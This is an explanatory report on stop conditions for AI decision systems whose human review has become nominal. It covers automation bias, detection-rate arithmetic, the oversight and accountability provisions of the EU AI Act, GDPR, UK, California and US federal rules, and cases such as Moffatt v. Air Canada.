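# When to stop an AI deployment because human oversight has become nominal

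## What is a stop condition, and when is human oversight nominal?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check what an AI system produces and step in when it is wrong. Organisations rely on it most where a mistake would affect someone outside the organisation, such as a patient, a job applicant or a person claiming a benefit. Usually, the AI system takes in the facts of a case and recommends a decision, such as refusing a claim. A person, the reviewer, looks at the recommendation and accepts or changes it. The organisation then acts on the result.

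Organisations often justify using a system known to make mistakes by saying that a person reviews its output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act likewise requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. But a reviewer can click "approve" all day and change nothing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) states that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight".

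A stop condition is a fact about a workflow that, while true, is a reason not to start or continue using the AI system there. The phrase is a working term, not a statutory one. If review has stopped catching mistakes, the argument for using the system has lost its main support.

### Reviewing cases, monitoring systems, auditing records

People can oversee an AI system in several ways. In case review, a reviewer checks each output, normally before it takes effect. In monitoring, someone watches the running system and intervenes when something looks wrong, such as a sudden jump in refusals. In a periodic audit, someone reviews past decisions in bulk. These correspond roughly to what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a human in the loop, on the loop and over the loop. Case review gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and reviewers start rubber-stamping when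 the volume is high. Aggregate review can handle high volume but detects individual harm late, so an audit in September does little for a claimant who was wrongly refused in March.

An organisation can and probably should use all of these at once. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient while a system designer checks many reports for signs that the model's accuracy is drifting. Only the radiologist can protect that particular patient, though, and organisations claim this kind of protection when they say that a person reviews every decision.

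### What effective oversight has to achieve

The most useful definition of human oversight to date is in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, the organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure, and somebody merely being present is not enough.

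The definition also includes a test of effectiveness, which is how much the oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. The number of reviewers, the hours they log and the signatures they leave are not part of the test.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels at which oversight can pass the test, each more demanding than the last:

- Handover means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, which requires knowing enough about the situation to take over safely.
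- Error detection means that a person identifies an inadequate output and decides whether to override it.
- Synergy means that a person overrides the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would alone.

Synergy is risky to promise for a decision system. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and co-authors of over a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were on decision tasks, while creation tasks showed gains. When an organisation says that a person reviews the output, it needs that person, at a minimum, to detect errors.

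*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions, all of them necessary for oversight to be effective. The reviewer needs causal power (an available action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see that the action is needed), self-control (the ability to keep paying attention and follow through) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job). The paper also warns about "pseudo-options", where the reviewer only seems to have influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections by default.

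Nominal oversight is review that formally takes place but has little or no chance of changing a wrong outcome. It is the lowest level of effectiveness, below oversight that is merely imperfect. A reviewer who misses a third of the errors still protects people from the other two thirds. The boundary between imperfect and nominal oversight is harder to locate. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting needs. The practical question is what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it, which Wilson and colleagues recommend asking whenever the phrase "human in the loop" appears. They call using the phrase without any such effect "humanwashing", after greenwashing.

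Human review can still work. Sterz and colleagues also point to research in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and to design choices that helped them. Whether a particular review works is an empirical question about that workflow.

### The four stop conditions

Four facts about a workflow each make nominal oversight likely:

- Accountability is missing: no identifiable person with authority has to explain the decision, correct it and bear its consequences.
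- The output is unverifiable: the reviewer cannot establish that it is right from evidence independent of the system, in time and at a bearable cost.
- The reviewer is unqualified: the person assigned to check lacks the knowledge or skill to recognise a wrong output.
- Review capacity is insufficient: there are more cases than the reviewers have time to check at the required depth.

Oversight can be nominal before launch or become nominal during use. Before buying a system, an agency can compare the expected number of cases with the reviewer hours available. An agency can also start with adequate review and lose it when case volume doubles, an experienced reviewer leaves, or a software update removes the link to the documents behind a recommendation.

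This grouping is a synthesis of evidence from separate lines of research in law, medicine, aviation psychology and computing, not an established standard. Other authors group the problems differently. The conditions of Sterz and colleagues, for example, correspond only loosely to these four. Their condition of epistemic access covers both the unverifiable output and the unqualified reviewer, and time pressure can undermine epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power.

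### How many errors get through

A simple identity connects the conditions to the people on the receiving end:

wrong outcomes that pass = V × p × (1 − d)

V is the number of cases, p is the probability that the system's output is wrong, and d is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch.

In an invented example, a disability-benefits office receives 400 AI recommendations a day, of which 20 (5%) are wrong. Five reviewers each have six hours a day for review. If they catch 80% of the errors (d = 0.8), 4 wrong decisions take effect each day. If they catch 10% (d = 0.1), 18 do. Over 250 working days, that adds up to 1,000 wrong decisions at the higher catch rate and 4,500 at the lower one. The office has the same staff and software in both cases, and in both it can truthfully state that a person reviews every recommendation.

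The higher of these two values is a common sort of modelling assumption. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, likewise assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI system flags, and repeats the calculation at 60% and 100%. The 80% figure is also an assumption, and it applies to an easier task, because a flag tells the reviewer where to look.

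Measured rates can be much lower. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside what they believed were suggestions from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these are not figures for a working clinic, but they show that d can be near 0.2 even among trained professionals looking directly at the evidence.

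The rate at which people detect AI errors in one workplace does not carry over to another. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice of any kind.

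### What pushes the detection rate down

A small model helps explain why three of the stop conditions lower d. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ). When κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 18% of the errors in one minute of checking, 63% in five minutes and 86% in ten.

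Lack of time shortens t. κ is longer when an output is hard to check or the reviewer doesn't know what a wrong answer looks like. If κ rises to 50 minutes, the same five minutes of checking find fewer than 10% of the errors, which is about the bad case in the benefits office. If an output can't be checked at all, κ is in effect infinite, and extra time doesn't help find errors.

The three still have different causes. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), which discusses AI-drafted court filings, notes that when a draft leaves out a controlling precedent, nothing in the text points to the gap. A reviewer can find it only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to do. On competence, the medical-education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI outputs more often than others do. *Why Public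 Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing and general-purpose AI, traces time pressure to the business case itself. Proper review takes the hours and expertise that the purchase was supposed to free up, so an organisation gets the promised savings only to the extent that it relaxes the review.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. The idea comes from aviation, where Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights and described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. In the benefits office, approving an unjustified refusal would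 be an error of commission. Automation bias makes the four stop conditions worse rather than adding a fifth, because people defer more to an output as it gets harder to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports this pattern.

Missing accountability differs because it can cause harm even after a reviewer has spotted the error. The identity counts every caught error as corrected. Suppose the reviewers in the benefits office catch 16 of the 20 errors, but the people with authority act on only half of their objections. Then 12 wrong decisions take effect that day instead of 4, because the reviewers had no power to fix 8 of the errors they caught.

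It may also weaken the motive to look, though the evidence is mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat-identification task with an automated aid. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the experimenters held them accountable. But Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. In a hiring experiment that BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes, reminding people that the final decision was theirs didn't help either, so telling people they are responsible seems to be a weak intervention.

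Requiring extra work from reviewers who disagree with an AI can weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after every override may let doubtful outputs stand. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which those who had to supply a correction for each AI error they flagged engaged less and accepted more of the wrong suggestions.

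### What the identity leaves out

The identity counts errors without weighting them by severity. A wrongly refused disability claim and a payment two days late each count as one error. Williams separates how often a failure occurs, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it, and a decision to stop needs all three. The identity also leaves out the harm reviewers do when they override a correct output.

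The error rate p and the detection rate d are not independent, because people check less when they expect fewer errors. A better system therefore may not make up for weak review. In Lijo's model, a worker who knows the error rate and weighs checking time against the time lost to missed errors lets through the same number of errors per thousand cases however good the system is, until errors are so rare that checking would take more time than it saves. Say an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and missing it wastes ten hours. Such a worker lets an error through in about 0.85% of all cases whether the system is wrong 5% of the time or 2%. The detection rate falls from about 0.83 to 0.58, and the better system only makes the work faster.

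That is a theoretical result about a worker who judges the error rate correctly. A worker who overestimates the system checks even less and lets more errors through. Lijo tested the effect of overestimation on AI reviewers rather than people. When he told the reviewing model that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none.

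## What does the law require of human oversight?

Laws deal with human oversight of automated decisions in two ways. The EU AI Act, the EU Platform Work Directive and the White House rules for US federal agencies require it. The EU's data protection law and its counterparts in the UK and California instead give people extra rights when no human was meaningfully involved in a decision about them. An organisation can avoid the obligations that come with those rights by appointing a reviewer, so it has a reason to appoint one even if the reviewer changes nothing. Both approaches depend heavily on how closely the law describes a real reviewer. Most of these laws describe the reviewer's competence and authority fairly well but barely cover workload.

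### What the provider must build: Article 14

The AI Act splits responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Article 14 concerns the design of high-risk systems, so it mostly binds the provider. In the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 1 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, using suitable interface tools.

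The article doesn't define "effectively" or set a detection rate. Regulators also have no settled way to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers options from simple checklists to expensive experiments.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The reference to misuse may apply to nominal review. A system's intended purpose includes the conditions of use in the provider's instructions. If those conditions include careful review, then rubber-stamping is arguably a foreseeable misuse that the provider would have to design against, though no court has settled this reading.

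Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the disability-benefits office in the earlier example, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows the medical report behind each recommendation, and a measure for the deployer might be a rule that a second officer checks every refusal.

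Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
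- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The fourth ability is the clearest safeguard against nominal review. A system doesn't provide it if it records a reviewer's objection but carries out the recommendation anyway.

The others are weaker than they first look. A person can be aware of automation bias and still not resist it. In the hiring experiment described earlier, a related kind of reminder, that the final decision was the participant's own, didn't help. Interpreting an output is also not enough to verify it. A benefits officer may understand that a score of 0.9 means "probably ineligible" and still have no independent evidence about whether this claimant is ineligible.

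Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Since police and border agencies are obvious users of such systems, the exception could remove much of the rule's protection.

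This is the only place where Article 14 sets a number of reviewers. Both have to confirm the match, so one objection is enough to block it. If each reviewer independently catches half of the false matches, together they catch 75%. But if neither has time to look and each catches only a tenth, together they catch 19%. These figures assume that the two make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic when both are looking at the same pair of similar faces.

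### What the deployer must do: Article 26

The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. When a system covered by Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them it is being used.

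Article 26(5) is the closest the Act comes to a stop condition. It applies when a deployer has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions "may result" in a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so the deployer doesn't have to wait until someone has been harmed. Under the product-safety definition that the Act borrows, the risk has to go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. The deployer must then tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and it must suspend use.

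Nominal review may trigger this duty. Suppose the benefits office follows the instructions but finds that its reviewers catch only 2 of the 20 wrong recommendations a day. It then has good reason to think that the system puts claimants' rights at risk, and there is a strong case for suspending it.

Article 26(5)'s express duty to suspend applies less clearly if the office has ignored the instructions, for example by giving reviewers one minute where the provider specified ten, because the article refers to risks from use *in accordance with* the instructions. Oddly, this means the duty applies more clearly to the more careful deployer. An office that ignored the instructions would still be breaching its duty to follow them, and it couldn't lawfully carry on as before.

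Article 26 also contains narrower duties to stop. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register. Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority. If that authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the related personal data. They may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from the search.

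### Is there a limit on workload?

A common criticism of Article 14 is that it names competence and automation bias but sets no caseload limit or minimum review time. The criticism is correct about workload, since neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets either one. Article 26(3) even preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

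Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, but it uses the word "competence" only for the two people who check biometric matches. Article 26 contains the general requirement that reviewers be competent.

The benefits office shows why the gap matters. Its five reviewers share 400 recommendations a day and have six hours each to review them, or 4.5 minutes per case. In Lijo's search model, if errors take five minutes to find on average, the reviewers would catch about 59% of them. With only one reviewer, each case would get 54 seconds and the catch rate would drop to about 16%. That reviewer could be just as competent, well trained and free to override the system as before. To object, a regulator would have to argue in general terms that the oversight isn't "effective", that the measures aren't "commensurate" with the risk, or that the reviewer lacks the "necessary support".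 Those arguments seem strong in a case this extreme, but they would be much harder to win if the office had cut only one of its five reviewers.

### The standard that might fill the gap

Technical standards could make these general terms more precise. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally listed under the Act, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirement that the standard covers.

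According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines for the harmonised standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

The number of the oversight standard has also changed. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervision agency, referred in its December 2025 guidance to a draft of EN 18229-1 that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. The draft that CEN-CENELEC put out for comment in May 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) is titled "Logging", and human oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft). DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of that draft, came out in August, with public comments open until 7 October.

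The draft standard's table of contents lists promising clauses on "Overload and conflict", the time available to react, reviewing oversight assignments and testing for automation bias. The part on biometric identification has a clause on keeping reviewers independent of each other, which is directly relevant to the problem of shared mistakes. None of these headings sets a maximum caseload, and the wording can still change. Until the standard is final and the EU has listed it, following it gives a provider no presumption of compliance.

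### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of these duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. The late standards were one reason for the delay, but the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards arrive.

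The delay also covers Article 26, including the duty to suspend. A deployer that discovers a serious risk in 2026 therefore can't yet breach Article 26(5), though it may be breaking other laws.

Legal 500 notes that a high-risk system already on the market or in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that adopts a credit-scoring system in 2026 and never substantially changes it might never owe these duties for that system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. Until then, the benefits office could in theory run an unchanged system without being subject to Articles 14 and 26.

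### Does adding a reviewer take a system out of the high-risk category?

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid them by putting a person in the loop, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. A system that assesses eligibility for public benefits therefore falls within Annex III with or without a reviewer.

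A provider can still claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk because of the limited task it performs. There are four grounds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming forms.
- It improves the result of a finished piece of human work, for example by clarifying the language of a decision without changing its outcome.
- It looks for patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review".
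- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

None of these grounds applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or economic situation.

Human involvement can help show that a task is limited, but the provider can't obtain the exemption just by requiring human review. Under the draft, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case has a decisive role rather than a preparatory one. The benefits office's system recommends an outcome for each claimant, so its role doesn't count as preparatory, however good the reviewers are.

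The draft's passages on human involvement and these four grounds contain no special rule for a reviewer who cannot overturn an output. For most systems, even a reviewer with full authority wouldn't change the classification. The reviewer's authority matters mainly for systems that check earlier decisions, where "proper" review has to be meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer has to weigh the system's finding together with the material behind the original decision, which someone who has to accept whatever the system flags could hardly do.

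Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) treats the system's actual influence on employment decisions as the key consideration under the draft. This test differs slightly from one based on intended purpose, and the two could give different results if staff rely on a tool in ways its provider never intended. Under either test, an ordinary CV-ranking tool doesn't avoid high-risk status just because a human formally makes the final decision.

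The guidelines were still a draft in November 2026. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reported that the European Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version won't bind anyone, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do, and those would be a more natural place to deal with reviewers' powers and workload.

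### Decisions without a person: GDPR Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, regardless of the AI Act's categories or dates. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or benefit would normally have such an effect.

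Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The right in Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would be almost worthless if one click by an employee were enough to make a decision partly human. In guidelines last revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight has to be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply an automated result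 without any actual influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

Courts have also examined whether formal human review was meaningful. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts after its software had flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't explained what qualifications and knowledge they had. The burden was on Uber to show that the review was more than symbolic, and simply stating that a person had looked at the file wasn't enough.

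The Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about the data behind her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision.

The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that people would be less protected if only the bank's action counted as a decision, because they would have to ask the bank to explain the score, and the bank usually wouldn't have an explanation.

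SCHUFA means an organisation can't always escape Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another make the decision. But the judgment doesn't specify how heavily the decision must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. A very high acceptance rate suggests heavy reliance but doesn't prove it, because careful reviewers will also accept nearly everything from a system that is nearly always right.

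In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a Digital Omnibus on data rules, separate from the one on AI. The new text would set out when solely automated decisions are allowed, rather than give people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier to automate decisions openly, so companies would have less reason to add a reviewer for show. A person would also have to look at fewer decisions. The existing wording applies unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

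### Laws that describe the reviewer more closely

The UK has already moved in a similar direction. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with rules that generally allow significant automated decisions if people are told about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

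Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes meaningful human review in its guidance on AI and data protection, which it wrote under the earlier law. Reviewers have to weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, and consider all the available input data as well as other factors. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The guidance says automation bias and a lack of interpretability can keep review from being meaningful. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat their decisions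 as solely automated. Evidence of checking is therefore part of the legal test, and a log of approvals won't be enough.

California puts its description of the reviewer directly in a regulation. The state's privacy rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business that relies on human involvement to stay outside these rules needs a reviewer who meets all of these requirements:

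- The reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output together with any other information relevant to the decision.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This is probably the clearest short definition of a real reviewer in any of these laws. It covers competence and authority, and its second requirement partly addresses verifiability by making the reviewer look beyond the output. But it doesn't require that independent evidence exists, and it sets no minimum time for review.

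A business can still use a system that fails the definition, but it must notify people beforehand, answer their requests for information about the system and in many cases let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes furthest in requiring capacity for oversight. It covers companies such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms, whose software assigns jobs, sets pay and suspends accounts. Article 10 requires platforms to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee and evaluate the effects of individual decisions made or supported by their automated systems. The people who do this must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the power to override automated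 decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this work.

That last protection addresses a problem that the AI Act mostly does not cover. A reviewer can have a working override button and still avoid using it for fear of being seen as slow or difficult.

The Directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. When oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may include modifying the system or ending its use. Workers can ask for a review of important decisions, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

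Even the Directive does not specify how many staff are "sufficient", and its staffing duty covers overseeing the effects of decisions, not checking each one before it takes effect. Inspectors and unions can still use it to ask directly about staffing, whereas under the AI Act they would have to argue from more general terms. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and they could add more precise limits when they do.

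### A duty to discontinue: US federal agencies

The US government's rules for its own agencies contain the clearest instruction to stop using AI. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which applies special requirements to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

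Agencies must test high-impact AI systems before deployment, assess their impact and monitor them in use. Operators need enough training to interpret and act on the output. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight and accountability, and a way for affected people to seek a human review or appeal where appropriate. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put these practices in place, and they must discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

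This duty is broader than the suspension duty in the EU AI Act because it applies whenever an agency misses a required practice, even if the agency has no reason to suspect a particular risk. A benefits agency with untrained reviewers, for example, would have to fix the problem or stop using the AI system.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. Limited pilot projects can also be exempt. The critical-operations ground raises a particular concern about review capacity, because the systems with the largest caseloads are where review is most likely to have become nominal, and they are also likely to be the hardest for an agency to do without.

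Agencies responded with compliance plans that set out their internal controls and procedures for ending non-compliant uses. A written procedure makes it easier to stop a deployment, because officials don't have to work out during a crisis who can switch the system off. But having a procedure doesn't show that an agency has ever stopped a deployment because its reviewers were no longer catching errors. The memorandum also lets each agency decide what oversight is "suitable", so an agency could comply on paper by assigning a single trained reviewer to thousands of cases a day.

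### The four conditions in each law

The table includes regulators' guidance where the law is general. Most of the duties in the AI Act row do not apply yet.

| Law | Who has authority | Can the output be checked? | Is the reviewer competent? | Is there enough capacity? | If review is nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers need authority and must be able to override | Overseers must be able to interpret the output; no general duty to provide independent evidence | Competence and training required | "Necessary support"; no caseload or minimum time | Likely breach; suspension if the system may present a risk |
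| GDPR Article 22 | Reviewer must be able to change the decision (guidelines) | Reviewer should consider all relevant data (guidelines) | Competence required (guidelines) | No express rule | Decision counts as solely automated and needs an exception |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Reviewer must be able to reject the recommendation (guidance) | Reviewer must weigh all available input data (guidance) | Competence required (guidance) | No express rule in the Act | Safeguards for automated decisions apply |
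| California privacy rules | Reviewer must be able to make or change the decision | Reviewer must analyse other relevant information | Reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output | No express rule | Notice, access and, in many cases, opt-out duties apply |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Overseers must be able to override, with protection from retaliation | Workers can obtain explanations; no general test of verifiability | Competence and training required | "Sufficient human resources"; no ratio | Breach; changes to the system or discontinuance if rights are at risk |
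| OMB M-25-21 | Agencies must ensure accountability | Testing and monitoring of the system; no check of each output | Sufficient training required | No caseload or minimum time | Discontinue if a required practice is missing, unless waived |

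## Who answers for a decision an AI system helped make?

Most of the laws in the table require a reviewer to have authority. Having authority over a decision differs from causing it, being accountable for it and being legally liable for it, though people often treat the four as one. Suppose the disability-benefits office wrongly refuses a claim:

- Causation is about what brought the refusal about. The software's recommendation did, and so did the developers who built it, the manager who bought it and the officer who accepted the recommendation.
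- Authority is the power to change the outcome, here by granting the claim.
- Accountability is the duty to explain the refusal, correct it and bear its consequences.
- Legal liability is an obligation that a court can enforce, usually to pay compensation.

The power to change a decision, the duty to explain it and the liability to pay for it can fall to different people. A supplier's engineer who adjusts a cut-off score may change hundreds of outcomes and never have to explain one to a claimant. An insurer may pay for a decision it knew nothing about. An officer may have to explain a refusal but have no power to grant the claim.

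An organisation should stop using an AI system for a decision if no identifiable person or organisation both answers for the decision and can reverse it. When a benefits claim is refused, for example, an official who answers for the refusal but can't reverse it can only explain it to the claimant. If the official who can reverse it answers to nobody, the claimant depends on that official's goodwill. Some decisions, such as a decision to operate on a patient, can't be reversed once carried out, so the accountable person needs the power to stop them beforehand. The accountable party can be an organisation, but it still has to name someone who reads complaints and can act on them.

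Organisations can fail this test by treating the system itself as accountable, or by making a reviewer accountable who has no real power.

### Holding the system accountable

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said they couldn't. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within a week. An employee eventually admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still wouldn't refund the fare difference.

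In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. News reports often say the airline claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but that was the tribunal member's description of what the argument implied. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of a website for which the airline was responsible. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

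As Business Law Today points out, this wasn't a court decision. It was also an easy case, because one company ran the website, made the false statement and controlled the refund. In the benefits office, the company that trained the model, the supplier that adapted it and the agency that uses it could each blame one of the others.

Albania went further than Air Canada in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system that had been a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, as a minister. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that he said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and that the government gave no details about human oversight. The National Agency for Information Society had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*).

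According to press reports at the time, the presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, the virtual minister. It's still unclear who signs each contract. Public bodies normally conclude their own contracts, so presumably an official at one of them still has to sign what Diella recommends. If so, giving Diella the title of minister added no one who can answer for a tender, and it may have made it harder to find the official who does.

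Since the appointment, Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the government used for Diella, has sued because she had agreed to their use only on the services portal. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* lists the defendants as the Council of Ministers, the prime minister, a private company and the agency, but not Diella. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that Bisha wants €1 million, and that a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case continue.

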